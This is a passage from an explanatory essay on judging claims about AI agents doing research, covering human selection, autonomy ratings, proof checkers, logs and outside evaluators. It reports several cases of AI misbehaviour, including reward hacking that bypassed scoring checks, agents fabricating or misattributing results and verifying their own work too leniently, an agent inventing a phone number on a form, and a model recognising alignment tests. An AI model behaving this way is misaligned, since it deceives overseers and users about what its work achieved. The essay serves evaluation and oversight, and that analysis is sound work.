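Lu and colleagues argue that without the human filtering, the same papers would still have existed, along with many others and at greater total cost. This argument is a good defense of the claim that AI wrote a paper that passed review, since no human edited the text, but a weaker defense of the claim that AI can do a researcher's whole job, which includes recognizing which of 24 drafts is worth submitting. The team's automated reviewer might have been able to make that choice. With its normal settings, which are meant for major conferences, it rejected all three submissions. After the team adjusted it to workshop standards, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had also favored. But three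 papers are too few to tell whether it could have picked that paper out of 37.

In their March 2026 *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues disclosed that they had "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage" and had submitted to no other venue. The second disclosure rules out the possibility that they tried many workshops and reported only the most favorable result. When Sakana AI announced the paper, it left out the filtering and said that the successful manuscript had scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The comparison is partly fair because human researchers don't submit their worst drafts either, but few of them write 24 versions of a paper and pick one.

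### OpenAI's curated case studies

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, November 2025) presented about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's model had helped scientists, including four new results in mathematics. OpenAI called the cases "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample".

A reader who takes this at face value can infer that each case happened and that a typical attempt probably went less well. If OpenAI employees and leading scientists went looking for impressive examples and described the new results as "modest in scope", GPT-5 was probably not making major discoveries at the time. This inference is rough, because they may have left out good examples for reasons such as variety or the work being unpublished.

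Some cases are more informative because the scientists disclosed how they came about. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave the model the first version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result, which its human authors had already done in a later version. The model got more than halfway to the best possible result. Bubeck says that this was his first attempt and that he tried no other paper. Success on the only try would have been unlikely if the model succeeded at such tasks less than 5% of the time, whereas one success in an unknown number of tries would be compatible with almost any success rate.

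But the collection could reintroduce the selection that Bubeck avoided. If 20 researchers each tried one paper, and only those who succeeded contributed a chapter, a first-try success would be unsurprising even if the model succeeded only 5% of the time. To rule this out, a reader would need to know how many people OpenAI invited to try and how many had nothing to report.

The physicist Alex Lupsasca disclosed that GPT-5 Pro failed when he first asked it for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it an easier version without the black hole, and it then solved the original problem in 18 minutes. Lupsasca had found the symmetries himself in earlier work, so he knew that the first answer was wrong and that it was worth continuing. Someone who didn't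 know the symmetries might have believed the first answer and stopped there.

The usual defense of such collections is that it is fine to show only the best examples when the aim is to show what is possible. This holds for results that readers can check for themselves. The four mathematical results are no less correct because OpenAI chose them, and dismissing them as cherry-picked would be as large a mistake as expecting GPT-5 to produce a new theorem on request. It would also be unwise to trust OpenAI less for saying that it curated the cases, since a company that doesn't say how it chose its examples may have chosen them the same way.

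The defense fails when somebody uses the examples to support a different claim. In a later post, OpenAI cited the collection as early evidence that GPT-5 "can measurably accelerate scientific workflows". Showing acceleration requires comparing the time the work took with the time it would have taken without GPT-5. The collection mostly offers estimates of the second, such as Bubeck's that most experts would have needed a few days for his problem. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who had no part in the work, criticized the lack of comparisons with other approaches and of the details needed to repeat the experiments, though he considered the progress over the previous year large.

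OpenAI could have drawn a better sample. To count how many people use ChatGPT for research, OpenAI (2026) analyzed a random sample of conversations from 2025 and found that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics had grown from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. If experts had graded even 100 of those conversations, chosen at random and with the users' consent, readers would have had a rough estimate of how often the model helps scientists, in addition to the dozen examples of how much it can help.

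## How much humans helped

Sakana AI's staff changed no text in the manuscripts they submitted, but they chose three out of 37. Whether an agent that gets this kind of help worked "autonomously" has no single answer, because the word covers at least six facts about a project:

- Who chose the problem. Someone who knows what agents are good at can pick one that suits them.
- Who wrote the prompt. Some prompts are one sentence long, while the one in Anthropic's protein campaigns ran to about 30,000 tokens.
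- Who built the scaffold and the tests. The agents that wrote a C compiler checked their work against test suites that humans had built.
- Who intervened during the run, and what they told the agent.
- Who picked among the outputs.
- Who finished the result, for example by correcting errors or writing the paper.

A company can describe one kind of human help precisely and leave the others unspecified. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proved 4,257 lemmas (small supporting theorems) in about 380 hours of model time. Humans only had to start the run, and nobody wrote a proof step or restarted it by hand. That accounts for interventions during the run, but humans had designed the scaffold and the checkers beforehand, and the lemmas came from Iris, an existing framework for verifying programs.

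### A percentage needs a unit

"90% autonomous" is no more informative than "minimal supervision" unless the company says what it is 90% of. Suppose a company announces that its agent proved a theorem "95% autonomously". The log shows 200 steps, ten of them taken by a mathematician. Eight of the ten were routine, such as correcting a file name. In the other two, the mathematician told the agent to restate the problem in terms of graphs and suggested the quantity that the whole proof came to depend on.

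| Unit | Agent | Human | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Hours worked | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Decisions about which approach to pursue | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Decisive ideas | 0 | 2 | 0% |

All four percentages are accurate. Readers need the last one to judge whether the agent could prove such theorems without a mathematician. Employers of mathematicians may care more about the six hours and how long the proof would have taken without the agent.

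The company can test whether the two ideas were decisive by running the agent again without them. If it finds the proof anyway, the mathematician only saved it time. If 20 independent runs all fail, the agent's chance of finding the proof alone is probably below 14%.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof for which Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, supplied an outline with the crucial ideas. The mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo turned the outline into a rigorous proof, in places keeping only the agent's statements and proving them independently. Counting lines of the finished proof would understate the agent's contribution.

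### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues documented human help unusually well in their App Store experiment, CRUX #1. The agent took 45 minutes to write a simple breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

Humans intervened five times. A human had to approve two-factor authentication because Apple deliberately prevents software from doing so. A human also had to log in to the developer account and, under Apple's rules, approve publication. The fourth intervention was a restart after the scaffold crashed. Kapoor and colleagues attribute these four to Apple's requirements or to flaws in their set-up. They count only the fifth as avoidable, when the agent had to ask for help because it couldn't find credentials the team had already given it.

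Someone else could reasonably count two avoidable interventions, since a customer whose agent has crashed won't care whether the model or the scaffold failed. The team described all five interventions, so readers can classify them differently.

The count also leaves out the agent's most worrying mistake. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the team for theirs. Apple approved the app, and the team noticed the invented number only when it later reviewed the logs. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on how often it needed unnecessary human input, and suspects that this may have contributed. Asking for the number would have been better behavior, but it would have raised the count from five interventions to six. A company that advertises a low number of interventions should therefore also report what the agent did when it lacked information.

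Most of the human work came before the run. Setting up the computer, the logging and the accounts cost $50 and took about eight person-hours, more than ten times as long as the agent needed to build and submit the app. The team also did two dry runs, which exposed bugs in the scaffold but did not involve Apple's submission system. This preparation matters less if the set-up is reused. A spammer who used it for 1,000 apps would need about half a minute of preparation per app, so Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

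Of the total cost of about $1,000, only $25 went to development and submission. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had reached a decision. It checked about every five minutes for ten days, or nearly 2,900 times. If each check counted as a step, the agent would have performed more than 99.8% of the steps, but most of those steps would have been checks.

### First Proof

Human help is harder to assess in mathematics, where a hint of a few words can help more than days of work. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research to find out what AI could solve without an expert's help. They had already answered every question, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had not put the answers online. They acknowledged in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) that the questions test only the last and best-specified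 stage of research, after humans have worked out what to ask and which concepts to use.

The organizers' website said that an AI "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of a problem, but the organizers did not enforce this rule. Participants ran their own systems for about a week and were asked to "ideally" share complete transcripts. Nobody formally graded the answers.

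OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes proofs written with "limited human supervision" by a model that the company was still training. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them, and they passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, humans picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI at first considered six solutions likely to be correct, but later withdrew its support for one of them, the solution to problem 2.

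Google DeepMind copied the questions word for word into two versions of Aletheia built on different models. Another model then followed a fixed prompt to check each answer and put it into the required format. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions. They did not ask the agent to explain steps they couldn't follow. But they did choose between the two versions' answers, and they admit they used their own expertise to do so.

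| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Varied; OpenAI later published examples that imitate them | The organizers' text, unchanged, plus one fixed checking prompt |
| Human help during the run | Suggested retries, and requests to expand proofs after expert feedback | None |
| Choice among answers | Best of "a few" for some problems, picked by humans | Better of two, picked partly with human expertise |
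| Problems probably solved | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10, with experts divided on one |

DeepMind's team published a verdict on each version's answers, so we can calculate how much its choice between them helped. Both versions solved three of the problems, and each of the other three was solved by only one version. Someone picking at random between the two answers would have got 4.5 problems right on average instead of six. The human choice added about 1.5 problems, even with only two answers to choose from. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts "a few" were, so nobody can do the same calculation for its five.

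Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* argues that OpenAI's suggested retries were strictly against the rules. Whether they were depends on what the staff wrote. "Try again" contains no mathematics, but "Go back to your second approach" identifies a promising idea, which on a hard problem may be most of what the model was missing. OpenAI's appendix contains examples meant to simulate the staff's interactions with the model, but readers would need the transcripts to know what the staff actually wrote. The announcement also doesn't specify which problems received which kind of help, so readers can't tell whether any of the five solutions came without hints.

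Requests for clarification are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues think a proof could still count as autonomous if a reviewer asked about a technical point and the AI filled in the details, as long as the question contained no mathematical ideas and the transcript is public. But they add that only an expert would know which point to ask about.

OpenAI's solutions still deserve some credit. Someone who suggests that a model retry something hasn't written the proof, and in the organizers' own tests, public models had correctly answered only two of the ten questions, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged the effort's weaknesses, calling it a side-sprint and writing that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", as The Sociable reported.

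Together, the two companies at least partly solved eight problems, while the public solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists better unreleased models, better scaffolds and undisclosed human input as possible explanations for the gap. In the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ruled out undisclosed human input by running every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems with no further interaction, and the organizers published the logs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomy of the systems as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. At least one of the four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

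To provide this assurance, the organizers accepted only systems built on publicly available models, which left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from universities. This rule excluded the unreleased models behind many of the most striking announcements.

### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have proposed standard labels, similar to the levels carmakers use for self-driving cars. In Google DeepMind's scheme, Feng and colleagues give each mathematical result a letter for how much AI contributed and a number for how important the result is. H means that the work is primarily human, C that humans and AI both made essential contributions, and A that AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention. The numbers run from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They rate the solution to Erdős problem 1051 as A1 and a paper calculating constants called eigenweights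 as A2, where the 2 means that it is good enough for a research journal.

Using two ratings prevents a common confusion, because an agent can do something trivial without help. But the rating for help depends heavily on what counts as "essential". Humans posed the eigenweights question, wrote the final paper on it, and corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the Erdős solutions, and level A allows all of this. The rating also doesn't show how many problems the agent failed to solve. The eigenweights paper came from a larger set of tests, in which the agent made no progress on most problems.

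Feng and colleagues propose supplying some of the missing detail with a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists in order what the humans asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three requests, for three families of mathematical objects, each followed by a fully correct solution. This is much more informative than a letter, but the cards have no place for the scaffold, failed attempts or human selection. For example, DeepMind's card for First Proof shows one sequence of prompts and responses and omits that humans chose between two versions.

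Other proposals cover research more generally:

- *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) classifies ways of working with AI in mathematics and machine learning. Even at its highest level, a human brings the question, outlines a plan and periodically corrects the course. The level alone doesn't show how much of the eventual result was already in that plan.
- *AutoResearch AI* (2026) distinguishes who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate the results. It then combines all three into a single scale, on which Lee and Seo's project is hard to place, because there the AI supplied the strategy and humans did much of the execution.
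- *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks systems from 0 to 5 by how much humans intervene. It states that the levels do not measure scientific merit, so readers need a separate judgment of whether the result was worth having.
- *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, rates each task separately. Its contributors put experimentation and deployment at level 4 of 5, but the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. An average of 3 would describe neither. These are the contributors' own ratings, though, and they do not cover the quality of the work.

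Epoch AI has a yes-or-no rule for its open mathematics problems: AI gets credit if the solution was "primarily AI-generated". This works when humans did almost nothing or almost everything. For cases in between, "primarily" has the same problem as "90%", because neither specifies a unit.

A reader who sees only "level 4" in an announcement has learned very little, because the schemes use it for different things.

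| Scheme | What level 4 means |
|---|---|
| *The Agentic Researcher* | The agent works through a human's plan, with periodic human review |
| *ZGCM-1* | AI plans and carries out work toward objectives that humans set |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | AI runs a research program, including its smaller questions, in a broad area that humans set |
| Feng and colleagues | The result is a landmark breakthrough, whoever produced it |

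### Anthropic's 80 to 90%

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used AI "to perform 80-90% of the campaign", and humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

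In the full report, published under the same title, Anthropic made the narrower claim that AI had executed about 80 to 90% of all *tactical* work, while humans served in "strategic supervisory roles". The humans chose the targets, built the framework the agent ran in, approved each major escalation and decided which data to take. The percentage excludes most of these contributions because it covers only tactical work, and the shorter announcement omitted the word "tactical".

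The AI's share of the work depends on how it is measured. The full report describes two example stages, in which the AI worked for between one and six hours and a human for between two and 20 minutes. Measured by time, the AI did between 86% and 99% of the work in those stages. But in each stage a human reviewed the findings and decided whether or how to proceed, so the AI made none of those decisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described attacks that ran with essentially the click of a button and minimal human interaction afterward. His description fairly reflects how little time humans spent, but it understates their role in deciding how the attacks proceeded.

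Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Its shorter announcement first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower speed is good evidence that no human was directing every step, but it can't show whether the percentage was 80% or 95%. Anthropic did not publish a calculation.

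Anthropic estimated that humans did 10 to 20% of the "total effort", but it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Its records would not include planning meetings, work on the framework or checks done with other tools. Those checks may have been substantial. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so the attackers had to validate everything it claimed.

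Security researchers outside the company were skeptical. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* reports that some asked why attackers would get so much better results from AI than everyone else does. Anthropic's report partly answers this, since only a few of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded and the model's errors got in the attackers' way. The public report has no logs or technical indicators, such as the addresses of the machines involved, that other defenders could use to look for the same group or check the account. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organizations where appropriate. There can be good reasons to keep such evidence private, but without it outsiders have to take the percentage on trust.

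The main conclusion, that AI did most of the hands-on work, does not depend on the exact number, but estimating how many more attacks a group could now carry out requires a more precise figure than Anthropic's range of 80% to 90%. If human labor is what limits the group and the percentage measures labor saved, an AI that does 80% of the work lets the same people run five times as many operations. One that does 90% leaves them half as much work per operation, so they can run ten times as many.

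## Who checked the result, and how

Nobody outside Anthropic could check its estimate of how much of the espionage campaign the AI carried out. Readers of most other announcements are in a better position, because someone or something other than the company's staff checked whether the result was correct. How much this helps depends on which mistakes the checker can miss and who controls it.

### What each verifier can miss

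| Verifier | What it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the original problem |
| Measurement by an outside laboratory | Whether an effect occurs in the laboratory's test | Faults in the sample or instrument, and whether the effect matters elsewhere |
| Hidden software tests | Whether a program behaves correctly in the cases tested | Everything nobody wrote a test for |
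| Expert review | Whether the work is right and good enough, in the expert's opinion | Errors in parts the expert skims or can't see |
| AI judge | Much the same as an expert, but faster and more cheaply | The same errors, and any blind spots it shares with the agent |
| The agent's own report | What the agent concluded about its work | Whatever the agent overlooked or left out |

The table lists verifiers roughly in order of how likely they are to pass a wrong answer, starting with the least likely. The more reliable verifiers tend to check something narrower, so the order isn't a ranking of usefulness. An expert makes more mistakes than a test suite, for example, but can notice that a working program is unmaintainable. A good announcement often needs two verifiers, with the second checking what the first can't.

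### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Nobody has to read the proof to check it. Lean would reject a proof that contained a sign error like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October.

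A human still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone might formalize it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n such that q − p ≤ 2." An agent could prove this in a few lines by choosing the same prime for p and q, since there are infinitely many primes and the difference is then 0. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, but it wouldn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

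The correct version of the statement requires that q = p + 2. Requiring only that p and q be different would not fix it, because in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The agent could still choose any two large primes and let q be the smaller.

The human also needs to read the definitions that the statement uses and check that the proof assumes nothing extra. Lean helps with the second task by listing, on request, every axiom the proof depends on, including the placeholder people use for missing steps. For most theorems, these checks are far less work than refereeing the proof, and they are easiest to trust when someone outside the company wrote the formal statement before the agent started. The 42% of OpenAI's October results that came with complete Lean proofs need only these checks to establish that they are correct, but the rest still need a referee.

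### Tests that pass while the work fails

Software tests have a similar gap between what they check and what people want, but it is usually wider. In August 2025 METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' developers 20 minutes to four hours. METR ran the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, and then reviewed a sample of the agent's changes by hand to decide whether the project could accept them as they were.

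The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

The sample is small. With zero out of four, the true rate could be as high as 53%, so we can't rule out that about half of the changes that pass tests are ready to use. Zero out of 15 is stronger evidence, because it limits the share of all changes that are ready to about 18%, less than half of the 38% that passed. The changes that passed still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one, while the original work had taken 1.3 hours on average across the issues. Both projects also have strict standards, and someone who wants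 a script for private use may not care about documentation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, and newer agents would do much better on these issues, but human review still changes the results of automatic scoring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's tests of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. Automatic scoring put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

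### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Reward hacking is especially dangerous when a company uses the same flawed test to guide the agent and to measure its success. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company reported that the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

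Within days, programmers outside the company had run some of the kernels. One kernel advertised as much faster than the standard version was actually about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the agent had found a way to cheat. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, in effect by reusing an answer that the standard version had already computed. The agent had also found other loopholes. The company apologized, tightened its evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

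This could have happened without anyone at Sakana AI being dishonest. The agent generated many kernels and kept the ones that scored best, so a rare bug that makes a kernel look 100 times faster would probably turn up and outrank every real improvement. A person should check the best results of a long search by another method before announcing them. Sakana AI deserves credit for publishing the kernels, since outsiders could not have found the problem so quickly without them.

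### 135 papers on open problems

Research without a known answer usually has no test suite, so someone has to judge it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. The scientists also helped set the criteria for a successful follow-up. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects with no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if their work was unfinished.

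An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each of the 135 papers with its code, its logs and the conditions. It failed 114 on integrity. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent hadn't done. Many submissions had several of these problems. Only one of the other 21 was complete, and none of the 135 met every condition for scientific success.

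The results varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. The 84% average failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the best agent fails.

The grading was also all-or-nothing. Each paper had to meet about 18 integrity conditions, so an agent that met each one 98% of the time would still fail on about 30% of its papers if the failures were independent. Four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments. Those records matter for checking the work, but a paper can be scientifically sound without them. The study is good evidence that agents could not yet carry out such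 a project to a scientist's specification without supervision, but it doesn't show that the papers contained nothing useful.

To check whether the AI judge was reliable enough to support these conclusions, the researchers asked the scientists to criticize some of the papers. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, about 80% of the weaknesses that its conditions covered, and 69% of the covered criticisms about quality and impact. Because the scientists were asked only for criticisms, this tests whether the judge notices failures but provides little evidence of whether it would recognize a success.

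In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions for integrity. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best marks, which is some reassurance that the original judge, an OpenAI model, was not just favoring its own company's agents. Claude was especially lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its developer, but the sample is too small to tell whether it was biased. An integrity pass rate therefore depends on the judge, although even the more lenient one failed most of the submissions.

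A smaller study that relied on human experts reached a similar conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Having worked on the same questions helped these experts judge the results, but it may also have made them harder to please. The study also covered only two papers.

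### Real numbers in the wrong place

To check whether the 114 failures meant that agents had invented data, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared individual numbers in 18 of the submissions with the agents' own files. Of 211 numbers given as results, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files, but as the result of something else. They could not find the remaining six, some of which may have come from earlier papers or from calculations that the agent never saved. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed, meaning that they are in the files but belong to a different result.

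In one paper, an agent reported the accuracy of the older method it was trying to beat as the accuracy of its new method. Another agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. A third reported a computing overhead of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, but catching it takes a different check. Simply searching the agent's files for the number accepted around nine in ten of the 53 unsupported numbers. An AI model with access to the surrounding text did better, but still accepted 19. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the wording around a number with the labels in the files, and it was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified.

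Most of the numbers that the program could not certify were also correct. People could trace 57% of them in one sample and 72% in the other. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by having its agents insert numbers into reports directly from the result files, with a link to the run that produced each one.

### What the logs add

A log records the steps an agent took during a run, including its commands, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. Two runs can end with the same score even though one agent solved the problem and the other found the answer key, and often the only way to tell them apart is to read the logs.

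For *RIDAR* (2026), Siow, Xin and colleagues collected 300 logs of agents doing research. In some tasks, they left the test data in a folder the agents could open, but told them not to use it to develop their methods. In 88% of the runs on one set of machine learning tasks, an AI detector found that the agent had exploited the test data or gamed the scoring in some other way. The resulting scores would have looked like ordinary successes.

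The detector found at least one violation in 299 of the 300 logs. The violations range from gaming a test to overstating a contribution, and since almost every run has one, knowing that a run has a violation doesn't help a reader choose between runs. The detector also makes mistakes. On 60 other logs annotated by human experts, 87% of its findings matched theirs, and it found 83% of the violations they had found. Many violations seem correctable. When a monitoring agent pointed out problems during the run, the average number left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

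Logs can also show that an agent cherry-picked its results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an Epoch AI study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned this. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection. Even a company that reported every run of such an agent would have passed on cherry-picked results, because the agent selected them within each run.

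Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58, the agents had checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, and the check reported that all 41 runs had finished. An agent's claim to have "verified" its results therefore adds little unless the check is independent of the work.

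Some facts about a run have no effect on its outcome. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, so its correct answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

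Reading logs can also raise an estimate, because some failures turn out to come from broken tasks or incidental obstacles. The logs of successes reveal some of the cheating, so a company that reads only the logs of failures will find the broken tasks but miss that cheating, which makes its agent look better than it is.

### Who controls the verifier

Even an excellent verifier is of limited use to outsiders if the company decides which of the verifier's findings they see. Sakana AI wrote the test for its kernels, ran it and announced the result, so a single bug could go unnoticed at every stage. Using a paid contractor removes some of that risk. The laboratories that tested Anthropic's proteins had no obvious reason to misread their instruments, but a customer typically chooses what to test and may control what the contractor can publish. A contractor publishing the figures itself, as Adaptyv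 did, is a good sign. An independent evaluator that is free to publish offers the most protection, though it can assess only what the company shows it.

In 2026 several AI companies gave outside evaluators unusually deep access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November), OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ in what each side can withhold.

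| Arrangement | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | Its conclusions, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR's report on four companies, spring 2026 | Any non-public evidence the company doesn't approve for release | Its conclusions, without editorial control by the companies; it also wrote each company a private report |
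| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Its own findings, within an agreed scope |

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and the limits of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but used free computing from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

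METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

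METR saw the redacted evidence, so the redactions did not distort its own estimate. But nobody else can check how METR got from the evidence to the estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have settled on a different number. The published part includes an index of benchmark scores that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data. Readers can confirm from this that progress probably sped up, but they have to rely on METR's judgment for the estimate of "about twice".

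That judgment is still much stronger evidence than a company's unsupported word, partly because METR has criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected among other things to the small sample in a staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

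Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but conveyed more confidence than the company had.

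Readers learn more from how a company used its right to redact than from the fact that it had one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could all withhold non-public evidence from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR kept editorial control. METR states in the report that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the redactions were trivial or removed the main evidence.

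A redaction statement cannot cover evidence the evaluator never saw. After a 2025 review of another Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a company that tried to game them. Evaluators also depend on companies for future access, which could discourage harsh findings even when companies don't pay them, although METR's public criticism suggests this pressure has not stopped it from speaking out.

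In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to disclose which claim they tested, on what system and tasks, with what budget and how many attempts, and how they looked for problems such as reward hacking or leaked answers. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception that could cover almost any item on the list. The guidance is sensible, and following it would have improved OpenAI's own release of mathematics results five months later, which left out how many times the model had attempted each problem.

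## What counted as success, and whether the result was new

A verifier can only check a result against some definition of success, and the company usually chooses that definition. The success criterion is the condition a result must meet before the company counts it. The comparator is whatever the company claims the result is better than. A result is novel if no one else already had it. A company can be truthful about all three and still leave readers with a false belief.

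Suppose a company announces that its agent "created a winning chess program". The program follows the rules of chess and wins 95% of its games, so the announcement is true. But its opponents chose their moves at random, and first-year students write similar programs every year. A reader who expected the program to beat a club player, or to contain a new idea, would be mistaken. The company could have prevented this by adding a sentence about who the opponents were and how common such programs are.

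### A compiler and a browser

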